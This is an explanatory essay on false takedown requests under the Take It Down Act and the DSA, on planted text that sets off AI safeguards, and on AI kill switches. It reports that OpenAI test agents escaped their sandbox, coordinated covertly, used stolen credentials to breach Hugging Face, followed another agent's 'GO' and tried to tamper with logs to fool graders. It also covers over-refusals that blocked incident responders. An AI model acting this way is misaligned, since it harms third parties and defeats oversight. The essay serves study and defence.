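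A Techdirt article calls the law "a recipe for rampant abuse" and expects platforms to remove posts without checking whether the requests are valid. The people most at risk are those who publish sexual pictures of themselves or write about sex, and the article names queer and trans people and sex workers. It adds that President Trump has vowed to use the law against unflattering posts about himself. A request to remove a post that contains no intimate picture should succeed only if nobody looks at the post.

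Whether a platform gains by refusing doubtful requests depends on how often the FTC penalises it. Suppose a platform loses $10 in goodwill and staff time when it wrongly removes a picture, and pays the full $53,088 whenever it ignores a genuine request. It does better by removing the picture whenever the chance that the request is genuine exceeds 10 ÷ (10 + 53,088), or about one in 5,300. If the FTC penalises only one ignored request in a thousand, the expected penalty falls to about $53 and the threshold rises to roughly 16%, so the platform does better by refusing requests less likely than that to be genuine. Both calculations assume that a platform faces no penalty for refusing a false request, which is true only on ZwillGen's second reading.

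The effects of a false request could also spread beyond the platform that received it. The FTC suggests that platforms stop removed images from reappearing by using hashing, which turns a file into a short code that software can use to recognise it. It also suggests sharing these codes through the services Take It Down, for minors, and StopNCII.org, for adults. This helps real victims, who don't have to ask every site separately. But a code doesn't show whether the person in the picture consented, just as a Content ID match doesn't show who owns the material. If a platform shared the code of a lawful picture after a false request, other platforms could block the picture without having seen the request.

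### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC opened a complaint site on 19 May and sent warning letters the next day, to a dozen websites according to Newsroom America. In its published template (FTC, 2026), the agency accuses the recipient of potential violations, including having no removal process, and asks it to get in touch within 48 hours. The agency also states that the letter is not a formal finding. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already told large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to have their procedures ready.

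In June the Justice Department announced a criminal case involving websites that had allegedly published AI-generated intimate images, and it seized their domain names. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* calls these the first domain seizures under the Act. NCOSE, which campaigned for the law, sees them as a sign that the law works. The seizures show that prosecutors are using the criminal provisions, but not how platforms handle the 48-hour deadline. On 23 September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still explained to victims how to complain about platforms that had missed the deadline.

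All these measures targeted people or companies accused of publishing the images or doing too little to remove them. The Act doesn't give the FTC a comparable task when a platform removes too much. No confirmed false request appears to have become public yet, so the critics' prediction is unconfirmed. But false requests would be hard for outsiders to find. Researchers discovered the fake copyright notices to Google because Google sends them to the Lumen archive. A similar archive of intimate images and the names of the people in them would be unacceptable, and an uploader who never learns of a request can't report it as false.

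Platforms could publish statistics on removal requests without exposing anyone. The Techdirt article calls for them to report how many requests they received, how many they rejected, how many removals they later reversed and which companies sent requests on behalf of others. It also raises the question of whether repeated requests count as strikes against an account. If they do, a false request could count against someone's account as well as remove their picture. Platforms already publish similar figures for copyright and spam, and the article describes it as reasonable to expect figures on these requests by the end of 2026.

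### How the Digital Services Act handles a notice

The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, has applied in full since February 2024. It covers all illegal content, from stolen photographs to threats, and other laws define what is illegal.

Article 16 requires hosting services to let anyone report content as illegal. In a proper notice, the sender explains why they think the content is illegal, gives its exact location and their own name and email address, and states in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. People who report child sexual abuse may leave out their name and email address. The service must handle notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" and tell the sender what it decided.

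A hosting service in the EU can become liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and does not act quickly. But under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, a notice establishes this knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A company that leaves a doubtful picture up after an unclear notice runs less risk than under the Take It Down Act. This protects uploaders from vague accusations, but it is bad for a victim whose picture looks consensual, because a reviewer can't see that she never agreed to its publication.

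Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a service that removes a user's content, shows it to fewer people, stops paying for it or suspends the account must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the user allegedly broke, any use of automation and the ways to object. Where relevant, the service must also tell the user whether a notice led to the decision, but it discloses the sender's identity only where strictly necessary. This would help victims of mass reporting recognise an attack, and it would also help someone punished for a message that a stranger had sent.

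Under Article 20, users then have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not rely on software alone, although the first removal can be fully automatic. People whose notices the platform rejected, including victims, can complain in the same way.

A user who is still dissatisfied can choose an independent body to settle the dispute under Article 21. A national regulator certifies these bodies, which should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. They charge users little or nothing. The platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses if it loses, while a user who loses pays the platform's costs only if he clearly acted in bad faith. The decision isn't binding, so the platform can refuse to follow it, and the user may still go to court. Meta's Oversight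 Board is not one of these bodies.

Articles 22 and 23 distinguish between senders of notices. A regulator can give organisations with proven expertise the status of "trusted flagger", and platforms must treat their notices as a priority. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform must tell the regulator, which can investigate. The status is suspended during the investigation and can be withdrawn afterwards. These rules could have stopped someone like MediaMuv's owners sooner, if the platform had noticed the false claims.

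Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" notices, and then to stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. The platform must consider how many unfounded notices a person sent, what share of that person's notices were unfounded, how serious the consequences were and, if possible, what the person intended. A platform would probably be more lenient with an agency that sent 100 unfounded notices out of 10,000 than with someone whose five notices were all unfounded.

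Article 23 has gaps. It doesn't stop the first false notice, and a liar can return with a new email address, as Nguyen and Pham did with their Google accounts. A notice based on a backdated copy may not look manifestly unfounded. If a hundred people each send one false notice, none of them is a frequent offender. The article also covers only notices of illegal content and complaints about decisions, so it may not apply to reports that an account broke the platform's own rules, which make up most mass reporting.

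Article 24 requires platforms to publish how often they suspend people under Article 23, with separate figures for illegal content, unfounded notices and unfounded complaints. A low figure for unfounded notices could mean that few people lie or that the platform rarely checks for lies. To tell which, a reader would also need to know how many notices the platform rejected as baseless and how many warnings it sent.

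Many of the companies in the earlier cases fall outside these rules. Articles 20 to 23 apply to online platforms and exempt small firms. The DSA treats search engines as a separate category, so Press Gazette could not rely on these articles against Google Search. The DSA also counts domain registrars and certificate authorities among services that mainly transmit information, and Article 16 does not apply to them either.

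### How often outside bodies overturn platforms

The European Commission says that dispute settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body certified in Ireland, reported in September 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of more than 1,500 rulings. But that share includes default rulings, which the user won because the platform had not provided the content for review, so those rulings don't show that the platform's original decision was wrong.

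Neither rate measures how often platforms make mistakes. Only disputed cases reach these bodies, and people who know they broke a rule have less reason to complain. Suppose a platform makes a million removals, 10,000 of them wrong, and 100 users take their cases to a dispute body. If 52 of them win, the overturn rate is 52%, although only 1% of the removals were wrong. The overturn rate could also be lower than the error rate, since many people with good cases may never hear of the procedure. The 1,800 disputes in six months are very few for three services with hundreds of millions of European users.

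The bodies might also have a reason to favour users, because users choose which body to approach. The DSA tries to counter this by requiring that the pay of a body's members does not depend on the outcome. A platform that believes a body is biased can decline to follow its decision. Even so, a rate of about half in the Commission's figures suggests that many people who persist have a reasonable case that the platform's own review did not settle.

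### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose a performer posts a nude photograph of herself, and a stranger signs a request in her name to have it removed. Under the US Take It Down Act, the platform has to decide within 48 hours and will probably take down the picture and any identical copies it knows of. She may find out only when she notices the picture is gone. If the platform offers no appeal, she can't make it reconsider, and the Act gives her no claim against the stranger.

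In the EU, the platform bears most of the cost of correcting a mistaken removal. It must tell her what it did and why, pay the staff who handle her complaint, and cover the dispute body's fees if she wins. Her picture may still be offline for months, and she bears that loss at first. Article 54 lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach of the DSA, but an honest mistake by a careful platform is not necessarily a breach.

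The consequences are different when the request is true and the platform wrongly refuses it. An American victim can complain to the FTC, and the platform risks a large penalty. A European victim can use the same complaint procedure as the performer, but the picture may stay up while she waits. A dispute body has 90 days to decide, and her classmates may be sharing the picture during that time. A regulator can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, but a fine won't get her picture removed quickly.

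The Take It Down Act does not penalize the stranger who filed a false report in the performer's name. Under the DSA, the platform warns him if it notices that he files false reports often.

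## Setting off an AI model's safeguards with planted text

Five people in Bangladesh apparently lost their Facebook accounts because of messages strangers sent them. AI services could make a similar mistake, because much of what an AI model reads comes from documents, emails and web pages that its user didn't write. The companies that run these models use software to scan requests and answers for forbidden subjects, such as weapons or hacking. The software can block a request, and the company may also act against the account. Someone who plants alarming text where a harmless user's AI model will read it may be able to get that user blocked.

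### How a classifier stops a request

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here usually "safe" and "unsafe". Some services use a guard model, a separate language model that classifies each request before the main model answers it. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, also labels the type of violation, such as violent crime. Developers train the main model itself to refuse dangerous requests too.

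Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers that can cut off an answer partway through. According to its developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, the developer must then remove or reword the passage that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation. Applications often resend the whole conversation with each new message, so Claude keeps refusing as long as the passage remains.

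Harmless text can trigger a refusal even when nobody intends it to. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces many unnecessary refusals to safety training, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, which the model learns to associate with refusing, so it may refuse an innocent question that contains the same words. The paper proposes a training method that reduces these refusals.

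### The 2024 experiment

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether an attacker could deliberately cause false alarms in an AI model's safeguard. They collected harmless requests, including general questions, programming tasks and maths problems. A program then searched for a short text that would make the safeguard reject these requests when added to them. It favoured text that did not look dangerous, so that a user would be less likely to notice it. The researchers tested the text on requests that the program had not used in its search.

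They tested three versions of Llama Guard, a small open model called Vicuna, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The share of harmless requests blocked depended heavily on what the attacker could see or change:

| Attacker's access to the model | Model | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) | Llama Guard 3 | 82–99% |
| Its answers only | Llama Guard 3 | 51–87% |
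| Its answers only | GPT-3.5 | 16–53% |
| Its answers only | GPT-4o | 12–16% |
| None, reusing text developed on Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |
| Control of some of its training data | GPT-3.5 | 57–78% |
| Control of some of its training data | GPT-4o | 2–13% |

The ranges come from different test conditions, such as where the text appeared in the request. In one condition, about 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of requests. To reach the highest figures for training data, the attacker also had to insert a particular phrase into the user's requests.

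Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted better because it reasons before answering. They did not test this, and GPT-4o is not one of OpenAI's reasoning models. GPT-4o's weights are also secret, while anyone can download Llama Guard's.

An attacker also needs access to the victim's software to add text to their requests. In the paper's main scenario, the user's program adds a stored template to every request, and the attacker alters the template through a software flaw or tricks the user into installing a malicious one. Someone who can do that could often do worse, such as crashing the program, but the researchers argue that blocked requests are less conspicuous. Users could still find the added text by inspecting the template, and the researchers recommend a manual check when many requests fail.

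Both existing defences tested reduced the number of false alarms the attack could cause, but the safeguard then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of safe ones, even when nobody was attacking it.

### Planted documents, pictures and code

If an AI system fetches text from elsewhere, an attacker can set off its safeguards without tampering with the victim's software. Many companies connect a model to a collection of documents, and the system gives the model the most relevant ones along with each question. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single planted document could make such a system refuse a particular question. The most effective planted documents were easy to detect, however.

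Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted text on forbidden subjects in three large document collections. They needed no access to the model. GPT-4 refused about 79% of the targeted questions in one collection and about 25% in each of the other two. The researchers had already excluded questions the system couldn't answer, so the planted text very likely caused the refusals.

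The planted texts made up at most about 0.1% of each collection. But these results required one text per question, which came to about 3,000 to 6,000 texts per collection. An attacker who wanted to block a single topic would need far fewer, and could put them on a public wiki or blog that the company copies into its collection.

Altered pictures can have the same effect. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made small changes to ordinary photographs and gave them to four open guard models with realistic requests, such as asking for help editing the picture. The guards had accepted nearly all of the originals, but they flagged 76–86% of the altered versions. The researchers could also make a guard put a harmless picture in a category they had chosen, such as violent crime or sexual content. This worked in 77–81% of cases on the guards they tested for it.

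This comes close to framing, because a user might download such a picture from a public website and upload it to an AI service, and would then appear to be submitting forbidden material. But the attacker needs the weights of the guard model that the service uses. Pictures made for one guard set off the others in less than 4% of tests, so a service with a private guard is much better protected than one that uses an open guard unchanged. Compressing or blurring the pictures lowered the attack's success rate against one guard only from 78% to between 61% and 71%.

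The evidence on newer commercial models is more limited and less worrying. *Acoda* (2026) tested whether programmers could use alarming text to stop AI models from analysing their code. Two small open models sometimes refused, but each did so in fewer than half of 30 attempts. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, ran similar tests on Claude Opus 4.6. In all seven, Claude recognised the planted text as dead code or attempted manipulation and carried on. It refused every time when readable code contained functions that really behaved like malware, but in a test where the code was disguised, it analysed the malware in full. These are very small samples from a single author, but they suggest that a stronger model can tell a dangerous program from one that only mentions something dangerous. If so, anyone trying to set off its safeguards would have to plant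 something that really broke the rules.

A refusal can also protect malware. Schneier (2026) reports in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that at least one malware developer added text about nuclear and biological weapons to spyware so that AI scanners would refuse to examine it. Conventional detection methods still work on the file. When an AI scanner refuses a file, a security team should therefore check it with another tool, and should not assume that the file is safe or that it has anything to do with the subject of the planted text.

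Planted text can also stall a safeguard without causing a false alarm, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found.

### The test string that Anthropic published

Until at least the spring of 2026, anyone could stop Claude with a line of text from Anthropic's documentation. An earlier version of *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a test string that always caused a refusal. A refusal can arrive in the middle of an answer, and with the string developers could test, without writing a forbidden request, whether their applications handled that.

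But Claude also reacted to the string in material that somebody else had written. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that a stranger could place it in a document, a support ticket or a shared chat. If the application kept the text in the conversation, every later request failed until someone removed it. Frichette regards this as a risk in how developers combine trusted and untrusted text, not a vulnerability in Claude itself. Developers could have filtered the string out, but Anthropic could also have made the test a setting in the developer's request, which a stranger's text cannot change.

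The blogger Aphyr says in *Blocking Claude* that he added the string to every page of his site because he was receiving a lot of AI-generated spam. When he asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused with a message that cited safety filters. He had a reason to keep AI models away from his writing, but a reader who only wanted a summary would get the same message and might think they had broken a rule. The string did not always work, partly because Claude often read a stored copy of a page.

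clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, describes a more targeted use. The post is written in the voice of an AI agent, and says that someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. Each scheduled run that fetched the page then stopped. Nobody has independently confirmed this account, but it matches what Aphyr and Frichette describe. The attacker needed only the ability to edit a talk page, which almost anyone has.

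Frichette reports that Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026, and the current documentation no longer includes a test string. The documentation advises developers to retry a refused request on another Claude model. It warns that a refusal is technically a successful response, so a developer who monitors only error messages won't notice that the application has stopped working.

### False alarms without an attacker

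Safeguards that are too sensitive can stop harmless work even if nobody plants any text. Many AI agents use detectors for prompt injection, meaning text that tries to give the agent new instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested several detectors on harmless results from agents' tools. One, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of these results and would have stopped 69% of the tasks.

The second figure is higher because a task can involve several results, and one alarm is enough to stop it. If each result has an independent 30% chance of causing an alarm, three results give a risk of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The same detector flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so its error rate there poorly predicted its performance inside an agent. Another detector flagged none of the harmless results in the same test. That is encouraging, but a detector that never raised an alarm would get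 the same score, so how many real attacks it catches matters too.

Training a detector to catch more attacks can also make it raise more false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) trained a detector on deceptive pop-ups that had compromised two web agents in about 90% of tests. After the training, none of the attacks succeeded, but the detector's false alarm rate on legitimate pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% with one agent and 76.7% with the other. Someone could then usually stop the second agent with an ordinary pop-up.

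Researchers have worked on the problem, but according to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), no known earlier method solves it for realistic, harmless questions about security. These tests also measure only accidental false alarms, and an attacker who looks for a detector's mistakes can probably cause more.

### Blocked requests and banned accounts

A blocked request usually delays the user by only a few minutes, because they can rephrase it, remove the document that caused the trouble or try another model. The delay can be longer if an automatic process fails unnoticed, as the Wikipedia case suggests. A suspended account is much worse for a business that uses the model to answer customers or write software. If Anthropic has suspended the account, switching to another Claude model won't help, so the business needs a second supplier or has to wait for an appeal.

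The experiments described here measured blocked requests or stopped tasks, and did not test whether planted text could get an account suspended. Shi and colleagues suggest that a service might escalate its enforcement after repeated alarms. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy among the reasons for a ban, so whether planted text could lead to one depends largely on whether Anthropic counts text that came from somebody else. Anthropic also uses reports from users for the services covered by the EU's Digital Services Act, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), so a false report could at least draw attention to an account.

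Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the numbers of bans, appeals and reversals for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives them for late 2024, and No AI Lockout, a users' campaign, quotes Anthropic's figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
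| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). Between late 2025 and early 2026, the number of bans rose almost eightfold and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. The success rate may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it became more willing to correct them.

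If every reversal corrected a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts, though some of those bans may date from the previous period. If the people who didn't appeal would have won as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because many banned accounts may be throwaways whose owners knew they had broken the rules. Anthropic also bans accounts created from countries it doesn't serve, so the total number of bans is not a count of dangerous users.

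The totals do not distinguish between these reasons, or between businesses and individuals. They also leave out how long people waited to get their accounts back and how many bans began with an automatic alarm or a user's report. Someone who was framed could be among the 42,000 or among the millions who never appealed.

The evidence on businesses is weak. A developer's blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately*, says recent reports show whole companies losing access to Claude, and suggests that billing and appeals may not keep up. Anthropic lets banned users on its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans log in to export their data, but exporting old conversations doesn't restore a company's customer service.

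A business may also be easier to frame than an individual. A shop with a public chatbot sends whatever its visitors type to the AI company through the shop's own account. If a stranger repeatedly typed forbidden requests, the shop could look like a repeat offender. The AI company could ask the shop to block that visitor before suspending the whole account, but the shop would need records that tell visitors apart.

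## Automatic shutdown of AI agents suspected of going rogue

An AI company that suspends a shop's account is usually reacting to forbidden text. In 2026 AI companies also began preparing to stop agents for what they do, such as breaking into a server. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. Stopping them sooner would have spared Hugging Face a lot of trouble. But a system that stops agents on suspicion can also stop an innocent one, and somebody could set it off on purpose.

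### The 30-minute rule and other off switches

After the breach, OpenAI set up its monitoring software to page security and research staff at any hour if it finds something severe. The software reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who are paged are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

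Under the rule, staff should pause the agent if the evidence is still unclear after half an hour. OpenAI's technical report also sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after the software finds something concerning, so a pause could come about an hour after the first sign of trouble.

A person still makes the decision, so containment is not yet automatic. But OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if the paged staff did not respond within a short time. The company's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

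SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and passes anything unusual to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The new standards apply to training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely.

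OpenAI wrote the pause rule for its own experiments, so if its staff pause one by mistake, OpenAI itself loses some time and computing power. If a company paused its customers' agents by mistake, the customers would bear most of the harm, so the company might be less careful.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product that companies can already buy from Salesforce's MuleSoft to shut down the agents they use. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials, such as passwords and keys, that the agent needs for its work. An operator has to give the order, so a false report would have to convince that person. But an operator who believed a false report about one agent could shut down every agent in the company.

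Anthropic monitors AI with an AI system that can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people, but Axios reports that the company is focusing more on testing its monitors than on automatic shutdown. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would stop working without a valid licence. A bill before the US House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal officials order companies to disable models capable of catastrophic harm.

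These proposals do not specify how much evidence should be enough to stop an agent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found "no clear thresholds" for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that AI companies' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. OpenAI's rule has since filled part of this gap for that company, but in August 2026 OpenAI was still developing its list of behaviours that require escalation, such as agents getting around another company's security controls.

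Without a threshold for shutdown, an operator accused of running a rogue agent doesn't know what it has to disprove. A copyright complaint at least has to identify the copyrighted work and the alleged copy.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI ran them on a test called ExploitGym with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, which could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck, mostly on those 198, looked for answers elsewhere. They found flaws in the server that let them onto the internet, and they also used the server as an improvised message board.

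On 9 July one agent broke into an online application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The next day another agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. On 11 July the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's own servers. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised program to administrator-level access in several groups of servers. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

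METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

According to Dubach, investigators recovered 17,613 actions from about four and a half days, an average of about 80 every half hour. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of these actions failed. She also quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who noticed that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the action. An attacker who wanted to cause damage would hardly do that, so a similar breach could be much worse.

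Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion partly with AI. Its AI agents then analysed the attackers' activity in hours, when people would usually have taken days. This supports the view that human defenders are too slow on their own.

But OpenAI had plenty of warning. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July after an outage and rebuilt it, then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The agents were on the internet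 again the next day.

The staff had two weeks between the alarm on 27 June and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. Under the August rule they would probably have had to pause the run, because the alarm was true and they could not have shown it to be false. But the rule covers only the most severe alarms, and OpenAI might not have classed a network scan as one.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made this estimate after the breach, when it had already used what it learned to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. Monitors may do worse against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

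If the estimate is right, the staff would have had time for a 30-minute check and many more after it. The breach is therefore a strong argument for answering alarms quickly and stopping when in doubt, but a weaker one for leaving people out of the decision, because a person who took the alarm seriously could have acted in time.

### Who else got the blame

No public account shows that anyone shut down an innocent system because of the breach. But several uninvolved parties came under suspicion or got in the way of a safeguard.

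Modal was the most visible of them. Hugging Face's report of 27 July said that the agents had used a test environment "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure". The next day, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) called the provider the second company the agents had hacked, but also printed a denial by Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer. Modal said the agents had broken into a customer's application, which let anyone on the internet submit code to run, and that its own platform was intact. OpenAI's technical report later supported this account.

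Forlini reports that Hugging Face "quietly" corrected its text on 29 July. Modal was under suspicion for only a day or two, and it had a spokesman reporters would call. An automatic system that blocked everything coming from Modal would also have blocked Modal's other customers, who would not have known why.

The application's name, CyberGym, also misled people because an existing security test related to ExploitGym has the same name. According to Dubach, Hugging Face issued another correction on 30 July, saying an unknown third party had set up the application and named it. The people who maintain ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's tests either. Anyone can give a program somebody else's name, so a name in a log is a poor reason to blame its usual owner.

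The agents used stolen credentials to carry out some of their activity on Hugging Face through real users' accounts, and to store files in the account of a user of another service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". These users had been careless, since their credentials were public, but they had attacked nobody. A service should cancel a leaked credential whoever is using it, much as a certificate authority should revoke a leaked key. But it doesn't have to close the account, and a permanent ban would punish the wrong person.

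Automatic safeguards blocked only Hugging Face itself. To investigate the attack, its staff had to show an AI model many of the attackers' commands, and safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked these requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face complained that the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own computers.

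Hugging Face's material looked dangerous because it recorded a real attack, not because anyone had framed the company. Hugging Face stresses that this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advises other defenders to have their own model ready. If the safeguard had suspended Hugging Face's account as well as refusing its requests, it would have hurt the victim during an attack.

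### How someone could frame an AI agent

Someone could frame an agent with a false statement, planted material or a forged technical trace, as in the earlier cases.

Someone could falsely report an agent for attacking them, either to the company that hosts it or to the company whose model it uses. The complaint may sound believable because many legitimate agents open hundreds of pages or test software for flaws. A host that shuts the agent down without asking for evidence makes the same mistake as a registrar that disables a domain because of an unchecked phishing report.

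Planted material can get an agent shut down in two ways. The agent may only read alarming text, and a monitor may mistake that text for the agent's own intention, much as planted text can get a harmless request blocked. Or the agent may follow the text and actually do something forbidden.

The July breach includes an example of the second kind, though no outsider was involved. One agent paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission and carried on, but other agents that saw the same board refused to take part. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, and it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

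If a stranger tricks an agent into attacking someone, it is still right to stop the agent, because the attack is real. But it would be wrong to blame the operator, or to keep the agent offline after the planted instruction has been removed. Evidence that an agent is doing harm is enough for an automatic system to pause it, but no one should be banned until it is clear who caused the harm.

The package server in OpenAI's tests shows how a false trace could arise inside a single company. Many of the experiments used the same credential, so a log entry with that credential did not by itself identify which agent had acted. Some agents also obtained administrator credentials that the server accepted as genuine.

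The agents replaced a trusted program on the server with their own version under the same name. Any other experiment that fetched the program would have run the agents' code under its own identity, and a monitor would have seen it as one of them. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The agents were trying to solve their test, but someone who wanted to frame another experiment could have caused the same confusion.

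### Is an operator harder to fool than a host?

A false report should be less likely to fool an agent's operator than a hosting company or another network. The operator can see what the agent did and often what it was reasoning about, while the others usually see only a complaint and an address.

By 16 July, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and a good understanding of what had happened on its servers, but as an outsider it still did not know which model was behind the attack. The agents had worked through other people's accounts, a Modal customer's application and various public services, so the visible addresses led mostly to bystanders.

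Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. An American model could also have caused a crisis if someone had forged evidence pointing to China. Hugging Face alone might not have been able to tell the two cases apart.

OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning, but for several days nobody there connected them with the attack. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later it stopped the ExploitGym runs because of an alarm about its own systems, but still saw no link. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them when responding to the breach. The name of OpenAI's package server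 and the Organization 1 account also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

OpenAI and Hugging Face found the answer by comparing their evidence. OpenAI's logs had contained the proof well before anyone there understood it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

This doesn't refute the claim that an operator is harder to fool. OpenAI failed to notice that its agents were guilty, which can happen to an operator who has complete logs but doesn't read them. To conclude that an innocent agent is guilty, an operator would have to read the logs and still get it wrong.

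The operator has a clear advantage in detecting false statements about its agent. If someone claims that the agent attacked them at three in the morning, the operator can check whether the agent contacted them at all. It can also check whether packets with the agent's address as sender came from the agent. In the Tor case, the hosting company was best placed to see whether suspicious packets had left a customer's server, and an operator with a reliable record of its agent's traffic would be in a similar position.

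The operator's advantage over a host is smaller when someone has planted an instruction, because the operator's log will confirm that the agent did what the complaint says. But while a host would see only the attack, the operator may also be able to see that the agent changed its plan after reading a stranger's message, as the chain of thought in the "GO" case shows.

Logs help only if they are accurate. An agent with administrator access might be able to alter them, and if two agents share a credential, it can be impossible to tell them apart. Some of the agents in July tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to deceive the grading software. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to change their tool-use records affected what its graders and monitors received. Operators should keep logs where the agent can't write to them and give each agent its own credentials.

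The host also can't simply take the operator's word. An operator whose agent really is attacking someone has a good reason to deny it, and an innocent one may not want to hand over private conversations to prove it. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted transcripts for their investigation, and they published their findings about five weeks after the disclosure. Outside investigators can settle a dispute this way, but they can't do it in 30 minutes.

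The claim therefore holds for most false statements and forged addresses if the operator keeps good logs and someone reads them, but it is less certain for planted instructions. It doesn't justify leaving every decision to operators, because OpenAI's staff saw a true alarm on 27 June and let the agents continue.

### When it pays to stop first and check later

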